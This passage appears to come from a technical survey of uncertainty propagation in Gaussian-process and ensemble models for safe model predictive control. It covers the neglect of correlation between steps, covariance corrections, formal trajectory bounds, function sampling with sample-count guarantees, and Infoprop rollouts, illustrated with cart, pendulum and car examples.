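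The baseline also lacked a terminal set and a fallback, so we can't determine from this experiment how much of the difference came from uncertainty propagation. The set-based controller itself used a Gaussian approximation to plan for performance up to 15 steps ahead, while its ellipsoids covered only a two-step safety plan.

### The unknown function is the same at every step

The Gaussian recursions have a more basic problem than the shape of the distribution. A GP describes uncertainty about one fixed function. If this function is higher than the model predicts at some input, it will still be higher when the trajectory returns there. The standard recursions ignore this and in effect draw a new function at every step. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, illustrate the consequences with the system

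$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + \theta,$$

to which they also add ordinary noise. The offset $\theta$ is unknown, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If it is constant, like an error in the friction value, the state settles where $x = 0.95x + \theta$, which is at $20\,\theta$. The long-run standard deviation is therefore $20\sigma$. If the system draws a new $\theta$ at every step, like a gust of wind, the variance settles at $\sigma^2/(1 - 0.95^2)$, which gives a standard deviation of only $3.2\sigma$.

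| Step | Constant $\theta$ | Redrawn $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0\sigma$ | $1.0\sigma$ |
| 2 | $1.95\sigma$ | $1.4\sigma$ |
| 5 | $4.5\sigma$ | $2.0\sigma$ |
| 10 | $8.0\sigma$ | $2.6\sigma$ |
| 50 | $18.5\sigma$ | $3.2\sigma$ |

The two cases are identical at step 1, so no test of one-step predictions from known states can reveal the problem. Suppose a controller uses the redrawn version and keeps the long-run mean three predicted standard deviations, or $9.6\sigma$, from a limit. It calculates a risk of 0.13% per step. If $\theta$ is constant, the limit is less than half an actual standard deviation away, and the risk is 32%.

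Assuming independent steps can also overstate the uncertainty. With a gain of −0.95 instead of 0.95, the dynamics reverse the effect of a constant $\theta$ at the next step, where the same $\theta$ largely cancels it. The state settles at $\theta/1.95$, with a standard deviation of $0.51\sigma$. Redrawing $\theta$ at each step still gives $3.2\sigma$, because the variance then depends on the gain only through its square.

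Writing out the variance for a general gain $a$ shows what is missing:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t+1}) = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t) + \sigma^2 + 2a\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_t, \theta).$$

The standard recursion leaves out the last term. This is correct at the first step, when the state is known, but every later state depends on $\theta$. In this example the covariance is positive from step 1 on, so the missing term has the same sign as the gain $a$. The recursion therefore underestimates the variance when $a$ is positive and overestimates it when $a$ is negative.

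*The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) shows that earlier recursions for general GP models leave out the covariance that arises because the unknown function helped to produce the current state, and calculates it exactly for a simple linear model. The published formulas it examines do include a covariance between the state and its predicted change, but only the part that arises because the mean prediction varies with the state.

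Ridderbusch and colleagues also show that shorter time steps can make the error worse. They study a system whose state decays at rate $a$ towards a level set by an unknown constant. With a time step of $h$, the standard recursion gives $ah/(2-ah)$ times the correct long-run variance. For $a = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, the predicted standard deviation is 23% of the correct one. If the controller samples ten times as often, this figure falls to 7%, because the recursion treats the errors at each step as independent and more steps per second give it more errors to average out. They add that more frequent sampling may also provide denser data, which would reduce the model's uncertainty and could partly hide the problem.

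In control, most states change only a little over a short time step, so the gain tends to be positive and close to 1. This suggests that underestimation is the more common danger.

The severity of the error also depends on the GP's length-scale. Hewing and colleagues model the constant offset with a length-scale of 10 and the redrawn offset with a length-scale of 0.1. If each step moves the state several length-scales, the function values along the trajectory are nearly independent and the standard recursion is reasonable. If the state stays in one place, as when the cart holds its pole upright at the goal, the model makes almost the same error at every step.

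Deisenroth and colleagues were aware of this simplification in PILCO. They write that the method builds on the idea of treating model uncertainty as noise, and they contrast it with earlier work that accounted for correlation over time by sampling the model's parameters. An ensemble merged into one normal distribution also loses this correlation, because in effect a network is chosen anew at each step. Particles can represent a distribution with several peaks, but they lose the correlation too if they draw a new function value at every step.

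### Keeping the covariance between steps

Hewing and colleagues correct the linearised recursion by computing the distribution of the whole trajectory at once. For a state with one variable, the correction works as follows:

1. Roll out the mean prediction to get $m_0, m_1, \dots, m_H$.
2. Compute the GP's posterior covariance between its errors at every pair of points on this rollout, and put the results in a matrix $C$. Its diagonal contains the usual variances $\sigma^2$.
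3. Build a matrix $G$ that describes how an error at one step affects later states. Its diagonal entries are 1, and the entry for an earlier error and a later state is the product of the slopes between them.
4. Combine these with the covariance $W$ of the random disturbances:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, \dots, x_H) \approx G\,(C + W)\,G^\top.$$

The standard recursion corresponds to setting every off-diagonal entry of $C$ to zero. With two steps, a slope of $a$ and no disturbances, the corrected variance of $x_2$ is

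$$\sigma^2\,(1 + a^2 + 2a\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's errors at the two inputs. For $a = 0.95$, this gives $1.90\sigma^2$ if the errors are unrelated, $2.85\sigma^2$ if $\rho = 0.5$ and $3.80\sigma^2$ if they are identical.

The correction can remove the entire advantage over the worst-case recursion. In the example with a gain of 1.2, the Gaussian recursion extended the horizon from 9 steps to 15. If the model's error is the same at every step, the corrected standard deviation at step 10 is 0.26 instead of 0.092. Two standard deviations are then 0.52, which equals the worst-case bound, so the controller can again verify only 9 steps.

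The computation grows with the square of the horizon, while the standard recursion's grows linearly. A ten-step plan needs 45 covariances between pairs of steps in addition to its ten variances. This is still far less work than simulating thousands of trajectories. In the tests by Hewing and colleagues, the corrected prediction was almost perfect for both the constant offset and the redrawn one.

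The correction failed when the gain was uncertain. In the system $x_{t+1} = (0.95 + \theta)\,x_t + w_t$, where the noise $w_t$ has a standard deviation of 1, the model's error is $\theta x_t$, which is zero when the state is zero. The mean rollout approaches zero, and the correction evaluates the model's uncertainty only along this rollout, so it almost ignores the uncertainty in the gain. It predicts a long-run standard deviation of 3.2, which comes from the noise alone. But the noise keeps pushing the real state away from zero, where the gain does matter. If the true gain is 0.99, the standard deviation is 7.1, and if it is 1.01, the state diverges. Sampling whole functions handled this case well.

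Ridderbusch and colleagues developed a similar correction for models in continuous time. Calculating the missing covariance for a general GP may be nearly intractable, so they approximated the GP with a series of linear models. They tested the method on a nonlinear system with nine data points and compared it with simulations of 5,000 functions drawn from the GP. The corrected spread was close to the simulated one, though slightly too small. The spread from the standard approach differed substantially from the simulated one, and the difference was larger with shorter time steps.

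The method covers only one state variable so far. It also assumes that the predicted distribution has a single peak, so it fails when trajectories start on both sides of an unstable point and move off in opposite directions, much as the pole can fall to either side. In a test of this case, the method followed only one of the two groups. Its predicted spread increased sharply at first, though, and a controller could at least use that increase as a signal to check the plan with a method that needs more computation.

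### The same neglect makes worst-case sets too large

Set propagation also lets the function change from step to step, so its sets can be far too large. The effect again depends on the gain. Suppose $\theta$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ in the system with gain 0.95. The set's half-width grows to $20\varepsilon$, which is exact because the most harmful sequence of errors is constant. With a gain of −0.95, the half-width still grows to $20\varepsilon$, although a constant $\theta$ moves the state at most $\varepsilon$ from zero at the first step, and at most $0.51\varepsilon$ in the long run.

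The table gives the long-run spread for each gain in multiples of the one-step error, which is $\sigma$ for the Gaussian recursion and $\varepsilon$ for the set:

| Gain | Correct value for a constant error | Gaussian recursion | Worst-case set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.2 | 20 |
| −0.95 | 0.51 | 3.2 | 20 |

The set is never too small, but the Gaussian recursion can overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty, and its output doesn't show which.

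### Formal bounds for iterated GP predictions

Some controllers use a Gaussian prediction as their final safety check. Before running a new policy on the machine, Safe PILCO estimates the probability that the policy will violate the limits. *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models* (2017), an early paper on this approach, uses moment matching for its multi-step predictions. Polymenakos and colleagues propose replacing the estimate in this check with a proven bound on the GP's trajectories.

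Let $\hat x_t$ be any fixed prediction, such as the mean from moment matching, and let $e_t$ be its distance from the true state. The method chooses a radius $K_t$ for each step. Let $B_t$ be the region within $K_t$ of $\hat x_t$, and let $q_t$ be the probability that the unknown function sends at least one state in $B_t$ further than $K_{t+1}$ from the next prediction. The theorem is

$$\Pr(e_{t+1} > K_{t+1}) \le q_t \Pr(e_t \le K_t) + \Pr(e_t > K_t).$$

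The state can be outside the next region either because it was already outside the current one or because the function sent it out from inside. The method bounds $q_t$ using a known result about the maximum of a GP over a box, then searches for the smallest $K_{t+1}$ that keeps the total below the accepted risk. It doesn't assume that the state is normally distributed, so it can handle the system with the fourth power, where moment matching failed.

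Hewing and colleagues list this work among the analyses that assume independence, and one step of its proof does assume it. The probability that the function sends a state out should be conditional on the state having stayed inside so far, since staying inside gives information about the function. The proof instead uses the unconditional probability $q_t$, which is justified if the state and the function are independent, but not in general.

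Fortunately, this is easy to repair. The probability that both events happen can't exceed the probability of one of them, so

$$\Pr(e_{t+1} > K_{t+1}) \le q_t + \Pr(e_t > K_t)$$

holds however the state and function depend on each other. The bound barely changes. With $q_t = 0.01$ and a 5% chance of already being outside, the published formula gives 5.95% and the repaired one 6%. The repaired bound therefore remains valid when the function is the same at every step, unlike the Gaussian recursions.

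The argument also gives a joint bound over the whole horizon, which is stronger than the paper's guarantee that the state is inside its region with the required probability at each step separately. If the state starts inside $B_0$ and none of the events behind $q_0, \dots, q_{H-1}$ occurs, the state is inside its region at every step. The probability that it is ever outside its region is therefore at most $\Pr(e_0 > K_0) + q_0 + \dots + q_{H-1}$. The controller has to divide its accepted risk among the steps, because assigning nearly all of it to the first step makes the later regions enormous.

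A more serious limitation is that the bounds describe the GP's trajectories, which may differ from the machine's. Polymenakos and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are a random draw from the GP they fitted, with the correct kernel parameters, so their guarantee doesn't cover a GP that is wrong about the system. The assumption does let them compute every constant from the data, whereas the theorem behind the ellipsoids requires a bound on the RKHS norm.

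They tested the method on the mountain car, a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and first has to roll back to gain momentum. After training the model on 500 random actions, they computed 90% bounds for a sequence of five actions. The bound on position grew from 0.02 to 0.225, and the bound on velocity from 0.02 to 0.595, so the velocity bound roughly doubled at each step. Of 1,000 trajectories of the simulated car, 91.6% stayed within the bounds. Bounds built from worst cases over a region usually hold far more often than their stated probability requires, so a result this close to 90% may mean that errors in the fitted model offset much of that extra margin.

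With a feedback controller, the bounds grew more slowly or shrank. For a slightly unstable system with one state variable, the bound rose from 0.165 to 0.186 over five transitions without control, but fell to 0.163 with feedback. Across the feedback tests, at most 9.6% of transitions violated the bounds, just within the 10% tolerance.

These tests covered at most ten steps and three state variables, while the cart and pole have four state variables. The method tightens its bounds by repeatedly splitting the region of possible states into smaller pieces, and in the worst case this work grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

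## Sampling whole dynamics functions

Sampling methods fix the unknown function before the rollout begins, whereas Gaussian recursions and worst-case sets let it change between steps. The controller draws complete functions $g^1, \dots, g^N$ from the GP posterior, each a possible version of the unknown part of the dynamics. It rolls out the same action sequence under each function and accepts the plan only if all $N$ trajectories stay within the limits.

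In the earlier system $x_{t+1} = -x_t + g$, with an unknown constant $g$ between −0.02 and 0.02, sampling a function means sampling a value of $g$, such as 0.013. The resulting trajectory stays within the range that the real system can reach, whereas set propagation gave a half-width of 1.0 after 50 steps. In the system with a gain of 0.95, a sampled offset accumulates as a real one does, so the rollouts need no separate correction for the covariance between steps.

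### Drawing a trajectory without storing a function

A function has infinitely many values, so a computer can't draw one exactly and store it. It could draw the values on a grid, but with 100 grid points for each of the cart's five input variables, the grid would have ten billion points. Fortunately, a rollout needs the function only at the inputs it visits. Hewing and colleagues describe a way to draw these values one at a time:

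1. Compute the GP's mean and standard deviation at the current input, and draw a value from that normal distribution.
2. Use the value to compute the next state.
3. Add the input and the drawn value to the GP's data, as if someone had measured the function there without noise.
4. Repeat from the new state with the enlarged dataset.

Suppose the GP's standard deviation is 0.02 at two successive inputs, and the function's values there have a correlation of 0.9. If the value drawn at the first input is 0.03 above the GP's mean, the value at the second is expected to be 0.027 above the mean there, with a standard deviation of 0.009. A method that treats steps as independent would center the second draw on the GP's mean, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the trajectory returns to an input it has already visited, the function gives the same value as before.

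These trajectories have exactly the same distribution as those from functions drawn in full beforehand, because a joint probability is a product of conditional probabilities. The controller removes the added points after each rollout, so every new trajectory starts from the real data alone.

Each draw must take all earlier draws into account, so later steps need more computation. Step $k$ adds a row to a factorised covariance matrix, which takes about $k^2$ operations. The total for a rollout of $H$ steps therefore grows as $H^3$, and a 50-step trajectory needs 125 times as much computation as a 10-step one.

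Basis functions avoid this growth. The idea is to approximate the GP by a weighted sum of $m$ fixed functions,

$$g(z) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \theta_j\, \phi_j(z),$$

and to draw the weights $\theta_j$ once. This gives an explicit formula for the whole function, so every evaluation costs the same and the work grows only linearly with the horizon. For many common kernels, cosines with random frequencies and phases are a good choice of $\phi_j$. In the simple examples of Hewing and colleagues, ten basis functions or fewer gave almost the same results as exact sampling, but they note that complex applications typically need hundreds to a few thousand. The sampled function is then only approximately a draw from the GP, and a safety proof has to allow for the difference.

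### Sampling while the plan is still changing

An MPC optimiser revises its plan several times, and each revision moves the trajectories to new inputs. The values sampled there must be consistent with each function's earlier values, so *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* also conditions each sample on its values from previous iterations. It samples the function's slopes too, which the optimiser needs to improve the plan, and discards samples that leave the band $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$.

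The optimiser corrects its guesses for the states at all steps together, so the method can draw the function values for the whole horizon in parallel. The guessed trajectories obey the sampled dynamics only once the iterations converge.

A pendulum simulation compared this method with the two main alternatives over 31 steps, using the same action sequence for all three. The reference set came from the trajectories of 200,000 sampled functions. The linearised Gaussian recursion gave sets that were much too small, and the ellipsoid recursion gave sets that were much too large. The trajectories of 20 sampled functions covered most of the reference set.

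In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with a horizon of 16 steps and a time step of 60 ms, one solver iteration took 32 ms with 20 samples, 51 ms with 40 and 111 ms with 80, so only the first two fit within the time step on average. To keep the amount of computation constant while driving, the controller also discards most of the values it drew at earlier time steps. The sampled functions may therefore change from one plan to the next, although they stay fixed within each plan.

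The paper proves that the sampled trajectories recover the true reachable set as the number of samples goes to infinity, but it doesn't give a finite number of samples that is enough.

### What finitely many samples miss

Each sampled trajectory is one the system could follow, so together they under-approximate the reachable set. A safety check needs an over-approximation instead.

Even when only one number is unknown, the samples can fail to cover its true value. Suppose the controller draws 20 values of the offset, and the true offset comes from the same distribution. The true value is equally likely to have any rank among the 21, so it lies outside the range of the samples with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%. If the true offset is fixed at three standard deviations above the mean, all 20 samples fall below it with probability of about 97%.

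Scenario optimisation is an established method that looks for a decision satisfying the constraints in every sampled scenario, then bounds the probability that a new scenario would violate them. The bound is simplest for a plan chosen before sampling. If such a plan fails for at least 5% of functions, the chance that it passes on all 90 of 90 independent samples is at most $0.95^{90}$, or about 1%. Passing all 90 is therefore good evidence that the plan fails for fewer than 5%.

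A controller, however, chooses its plan using the samples, so the plan may suit those 90 functions better than others. Scenario theory corrects for this, but Prajapat and colleagues point out that for non-convex problems, which include most planning with nonlinear dynamics, it typically gives guarantees only after the optimiser has found its solution. Scenario methods also assume that the true dynamics follow the distribution that generated the samples. A plan that fails for 1% of sampled functions may fail every time for this cart, if the cart's friction is in that 1%.

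### One sample close to the truth

Prajapat and colleagues require only that one of the $N$ sampled functions differ from the true function $g$ by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ at every input, rather than that the samples cover the reachable set. Nobody knows which function is that close, so the controller checks all $N$ and adds a margin for the remaining error.

The proof treats $g$ as fixed and assumes, as the theorems behind the one-step bounds do, that its RKHS norm is at most a known $B$. It uses the GP only to generate candidate functions. The key quantity is therefore the probability $p$ that a single draw is within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ everywhere. The proof bounds $p$ from below in three steps.

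It begins with the small-ball probability, the chance that a function drawn from the GP prior with mean zero stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ at every input:

$$\Pr\left(|g^n(z)| < \varepsilon \text{ for all } z\right) = e^{-\phi(\varepsilon)}.$$

The exponent $\phi(\varepsilon)$ depends on the kernel and grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With a squared-exponential kernel, the inputs must lie in a bounded region, because over an unbounded space every draw exceeds $\varepsilon$ somewhere.

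Conditioning on data only makes draws more concentrated than they were under the prior, so a posterior draw stays within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior mean $\mu$ with at least this probability.

Finally, it moves the target from $\mu$ to the true function. A standard normal variable shows the cost of such a shift. It lands near 3 less often than near 0, but the probability of landing within $\varepsilon$ of 3 is still at least $e^{-3^2/2}$, or 1.1%, of the probability of landing within $\varepsilon$ of 0. The same rule holds for functions, with the norm of $g - \mu$ under the posterior kernel in place of the distance 3. If $C$ is an upper bound on half the square of this norm, then

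$$p \ge e^{-(C + \phi(\varepsilon))}.$$

The controller can compute $C$ from the data, $B$ and the one-step confidence bound, and the result is valid with probability at least $1-\delta/2$.

### How many samples this takes

All $N$ independent draws miss with probability at most $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to $\delta/2$ gives the required number of samples:

$$N \ge \frac{\log(\delta/2)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

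With $\delta = 0.01$ and $p = 0.001$, this is $-5.298 / -0.0010005$, so the controller needs 5,296 samples. The table gives the count for other values:

| $p$ | $\delta = 0.01$ | $\delta = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 94 |
| 0.01 | 528 | 986 |
| 0.001 | 5,296 | 9,899 |
| 0.000001 | 5.3 million | 9.9 million |

Reducing the risk $\delta$ a hundredfold less than doubles the number of samples $N$. But $N$ is roughly proportional to $1/p$, and $p$ can be extremely small. If the unknown part of the dynamics has several outputs, one draw has to be close in all of them at once, and their probabilities multiply. With $p = 0.1$ for one output, 51 samples are enough, but three such outputs have a joint $p$ of 0.001 and need 5,296 samples.

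A smaller tolerance reduces $p$ further. For the squared-exponential kernel, $\phi(\varepsilon)$ grows at most like $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{1+d}$, where $d$ is the number of GP inputs. Suppose it grows this fast, with two inputs and $\phi = 5$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the logarithm doubles, so $\phi$ rises eightfold to 40, and the number of samples increases by a factor of more than $10^{15}$. With the cart's five inputs, $\phi$ would rise 64-fold. Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, have an even worse bound, in which $N$ grows exponentially with a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

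The constant $C$ can increase the number of samples just as much. It contains the term $B^2/2$, so raising the norm bound from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of samples by more than 160,000. With noisy data, $C$ also contains half of $\beta^2\sigma^2(z_i)/\lambda^2$ for every recorded input $z_i$. At an input far from all the others, $\sigma$ is about equal to the noise level $\lambda$. With $\beta = 3$, each such input adds about 4.5 to the exponent, and ten of them multiply the number of samples by more than $10^{19}$.

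Prajapat and colleagues also derive a version for noise with a known maximum. This version doesn't need the confidence bound, so the count uses $\log\delta$ instead of $\log(\delta/2)$. More importantly, $C$ can stay small if this maximum and the model's errors at the recorded inputs are both small compared with the $\lambda$ in the GP formulas. Their simulations use this version.

### A tube around every sample

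Suppose sample $n$ is the close one. Its rollout and the true trajectory start from the same state and receive the same actions, and their dynamics differ by less than $\varepsilon$ at any input. The error recursion for one-step errors then applies with the sample as the model. If random disturbances never exceed $\bar w$, the true state at step $k$ lies within

$$r_k = (\varepsilon + \bar w)\left(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}\right)$$

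of the sample's state, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. Any factor by which the known physics scales the effect of $g$ multiplies the radius too. The reachable set $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the union of balls with this radius around all $N$ sampled states.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, these sets contain the true state at every step. As with a uniform one-step bound, this joint guarantee doesn't weaken as the horizon grows, because it depends only on the single event that one of the samples is close to $g$ everywhere. It also holds for any action sequence, including one that an optimiser has fitted to the samples.

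Suppose the system is $x_{t+1} = -x_t + g$, and the controller draws $g$ uniformly between −0.02 and 0.02 and sets $\varepsilon = 0.002$. Each draw has at least a 5% chance of being within 0.002 of the true value, even if the true value is at the edge of the range. With 90 draws, the chance that none is this close is at most 1%. With $L = 1$ and no disturbances, the radius is 0.1 after 50 steps, so the computed sets extend at most about 0.12 from zero. This is about an eighth of the 1.0 from set propagation, but six times the true limit of 0.02.

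Sampling also helps when the system is unstable. With $L = 1.2$, a one-step error of 0.02 used up a margin of 0.5 after 9 steps. If sampling leaves a remainder of 0.002, the tube stays within that margin for 21 steps, though the plan must also leave room for the spread of the samples. The tube still grows exponentially, and sampling can't reduce the disturbance bound $\bar w$. If disturbances can reach 0.02, lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.002 shrinks the tube by less than half. The theorem doesn't cover normally distributed gusts, although Prajapat and colleagues suggest combining it with other methods that do.

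### Removing falsified samples

To keep its guarantee, an MPC controller must always find a safe plan when it replans, a property called recursive feasibility. The rest of the old plan plus a final action from a backup controller may not qualify as safe, because all the sampled trajectories restart from the measured state at each replan. A function that predicted the last step badly may predict a very different path from there, and this path may break a limit even though the real system is in no danger.

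The solution is to remove such functions. For each sample, the controller compares the old prediction with the new one under the remaining actions. If the two differ by more than

$$c_i = L^i(\varepsilon + \bar w) + 2\varepsilon\left(1 + L + \dots + L^{i-1}\right)$$

at the state $i$ steps after the new measurement, it drops the sample for good. The function close to the truth can never differ by more than this, so it always survives. For $i = 0$, the test simply compares the prediction with the measurement. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and $\bar w = 0.001$, a function that predicted a cart position of 2.510 is out if the cart arrives at 2.520.

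The controller draws its functions once and then only removes some, so a single $\delta$ covers the entire run. The remaining functions also fit the observed motion better, which gives the controller more freedom in choosing new plans. If no functions remain, either the draw was unlucky or one of the assumptions is wrong.

However, recursive feasibility requires wider margins. The margin at step $i$ is the sum $c_0 + \dots + c_{i-1}$. With $L = 1$ and no disturbances, this is $\varepsilon i^2$, compared with a tube radius of $\varepsilon i$, so at step 30 it is 30 times as wide. If the sampled functions have a known Lipschitz constant of their own, $c_i$ is $\varepsilon + \bar w$ times the $i$-th power of that constant, and the extra width disappears.

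### The car and the pendulum

Prajapat and colleagues tested their reachable sets on a simulated car making an emergency lane change. The GP learned how heading and steering angle affect the car's position and heading from 45 noise-free data points. The prediction covered 51 steps of 60 ms, or about three seconds. They used 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples and calculated the tolerance $\varepsilon$ that each sample size could guarantee at a risk of 1%.

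More samples gave tighter sets, and with enough samples the sets stayed within the track for the whole manoeuvre. Beyond a certain number of samples, $\varepsilon$ hardly improved. In the same test, the ellipsoid recursion became unusable within 14 steps.

This success is partly due to a very favourable $L$. Adding feedback and measuring distances in a suitably weighted norm reduced it to 1.0016, so over 51 steps the sum $1 + L + \dots + L^{50}$ is only about 53. With $L = 1.2$ it would be about 55,000, and the tube would be a thousand times as wide for the same $\varepsilon$. The ellipsoids rely on global Lipschitz bounds, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from sampling. The test also covered only prediction, for an action sequence optimised in advance on the true dynamics.

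A second simulation tested the full controller, including the removal of falsified samples, on a pendulum that had to come to rest upright without exceeding a speed limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, $\delta = 0.001$ and disturbances of at most 0.0001, the formula required only 70 samples, which implies that each draw had about a 9% chance of being close enough. This was an easy case because the unknown part had two inputs and one output, and 36 data points covered its range on a regular grid. Feedback also made the system stable, with $L = 0.96$, which limits the tube to 25 times the one-step remainder however long the horizon.

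The pendulum reached the upright position and respected all the limits. One solver iteration took about 105 ms on average, with the sampling on a fast graphics card, but the pendulum's time step was 15 ms. The controller would have to be seven times faster to run on a real pendulum with the same settings.

### How far to trust the count

In these tests, the sample counts relied on an estimated small-ball probability. The known bounds on $\phi(\varepsilon)$ contain unspecified constants, so Prajapat and colleagues drew functions from the posterior and counted how many stayed within $\varepsilon$ of the mean. This is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't account for the error in the estimate. If the true probability is 0.001, then 10,000 draws contain about 10 hits, give or take 3. Suppose the controller uses 5,296 samples based on an estimate of $p = 0.001$, when $p$ is really 0.0007. The chance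 that every sample misses is then 2.5% instead of 0.5%. Each draw can also be checked at only a finite number of inputs, so a function that deviates from the mean by more than $\varepsilon$ only between those inputs is wrongly counted as a hit.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ raises a similar problem. The theorem requires its value for the true dynamics, but the simulations used a value computed from the slopes of sampled functions. The norm bound $B$ is no easier to find than it was for the one-step bounds.

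Adding samples narrows the tube around each one, but the samples also span a wider range, and the plan has to be safe for all of them. At a single input, the highest of 20 draws is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 20 million is more than 5 above it. A controller with very many samples therefore has to guard against some functions that are less plausible than any inside a typical confidence band. Discarding the functions that leave the band, as in the pendulum comparison with 20 samples, would limit this effect.

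### Fewer samples and a weaker guarantee

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem to policies that learn over many episodes. Its method draws functions from the prior and, after each episode, clips them to the current confidence band. If the band contains the true function, clipping never moves a sample farther from that function, so the sample that was close to it remains close.

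Safety here means that the expected total cost of an episode stays below a limit. Individual trajectories may exceed it. In return, the margin no longer contains powers of $L$. With normally distributed process noise of standard deviation $\sigma_w$, two similar models produce overlapping distributions of trajectories, and their expected costs differ by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{p_x}\,\frac{T^2 c_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

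where $p_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ is the episode length and $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step. Growth with $T^2$ is much slower than exponential growth, but the bound can still be useless in practice. With four state variables, 50 steps, $c_{\max} = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, a tolerance of 0.001 gives a margin of 50, which is the highest total cost possible. A margin of 1 would require a tolerance of 0.00002, and the number of samples would explode.

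The experiments used 30 samples instead of the theoretical number. In simulated swing-up tasks with a pendulum and a cart-pole, the algorithm stayed within its cost limit throughout training in all five runs of each task. A version that checked only the mean prediction violated the limit in both tasks.

However, these runs drew a new function value at every step, which the theory doesn't allow. A separate comparison found no violations with either independent redrawing or fixed functions drawn once from the prior. Fixed functions drawn from the updated posterior before each episode caused small violations on the cart-pole. The comparison used five runs per method and limited only the average cost, so it is weak evidence that redrawing is harmless, especially when every trajectory has to satisfy the constraint. For systems too large for a GP, the same work replaces the sampled functions with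 an ensemble of five neural networks, to which its theorems don't apply.

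## Neural network ensembles and learned latent models

The guarantees for ellipsoids and for sampled functions both depend on a GP, and exact GPs become impractical for larger machines. In a drone benchmark, Frauenknecht and colleagues start from 65,536 recorded steps. A kernel matrix for that many inputs has 4.3 billion entries and needs about 34 gigabytes. Since computation grows with $N^3$, fitting this GP would take roughly 80 million times as much computation as fitting one to the 150 points Koller and colleagues used.

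Approximate GPs need less computation, but data are still sparse when there are many variables. The Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, has 17 state variables and six action variables, and a grid with only two values for each of these 23 variables has 8.4 million points. With realistic amounts of data, most inputs are far from any recorded one, so $\sigma$ is close to its prior value there.

A neural network needs no kernel matrix, and its prediction time doesn't depend on the amount of training data. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) explain in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that engineers usually choose a probabilistic ensemble over a single network because a network without any uncertainty estimate tends to overfit the small amount of data available early in training.

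### Errors that all the networks share

An ensemble's disagreement can reveal only the errors that differ between its members. Suppose network $i$ predicts $f(z) + b(z) + d_i(z)$, where $b$ is an error shared by all the networks and $d_i$ is specific to network $i$. The shared error cancels when we compare the predictions. If $b$ is 0.1 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, a controller that multiplies the disagreement by 3 allows for an error of 0.03, which is less than a third of the shared error.

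The networks are likely to share errors because they usually have the same architecture and are trained on resamples of the same recordings. If no recording covers the worn patch on the cart's rail, all five networks may apply the friction they fitted elsewhere, so that their predictions for the patch agree closely but are wrong.

The 2026 overview by Frauenknecht and colleagues contains a bound on how far a model can overestimate a policy's total reward. The bound depends on the largest difference between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, within the region where the controller uses the model. Measuring this difference requires knowing the true dynamics, so Frauenknecht and colleagues use disagreement among the networks as a proxy, assuming the networks have enough capacity. In a low-dimensional example, disagreement was high where the model was inaccurate. This supports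 using the proxy, but it doesn't provide a number like the GP's $\beta$ that turns disagreement into an error bound.

### Trajectory sampling

The standard way to roll out an ensemble is trajectory sampling, which Chua and colleagues introduced. The controller simulates many copies of the system, called particles. For each particle, it picks one network, draws the next state from the normal distribution that network predicts, and repeats the process from that state.

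In one version, which Frauenknecht and colleagues describe as typical, every particle gets a newly drawn network at each step. In the other, a particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout.

The choice matters because, as in GP predictions, redrawing the unknown function at each step lets its errors partly cancel. A particle that keeps its network follows one possible version of the dynamics throughout, much like a rollout of a sampled GP function. But a typical ensemble contains only five versions. Even if the true dynamics were statistically indistinguishable from the members, the true value of a single unknown parameter, such as friction, would fall outside the range of the members' five values one time in three.

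### Infoprop

Infoprop is a rollout method that tries to reproduce the randomness of the real system and leave out the spread that comes from the model's ignorance. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the networks' predictions as noisy readings of the same quantity. If network $i$ of $M$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a covariance $\Sigma_i$, the combined prediction is

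$$\bar\Sigma = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \Sigma_i^{-1}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\Sigma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i.$$

Networks that predict less noise get more weight in the mean. The covariance $\bar\Sigma$ is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement is the spread of the means around $\bar\mu$:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^\top.$$

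Suppose two networks predict a cart position of 1.0 and 1.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $\bar\mu = 1.1$, and $\bar\Sigma$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are both 0.01. Trajectory sampling draws from both sources of spread, so its variance is 0.02, while an Infoprop rollout has a variance of 0.01.

The method could simply draw the next state from the combined prediction, but that would say nothing about how reliable the prediction is. It therefore draws a state $\hat s$ by trajectory sampling and then asks where the real system would have gone, given this draw. The answer is a normal distribution with mean $\bar\mu + \Gamma(\hat s - \bar\mu)$ and covariance $(I - \Gamma)\bar\Sigma$, where

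$$\Gamma = \bar\Sigma\,(\bar\Sigma + \hat\Sigma)^{-1}.$$

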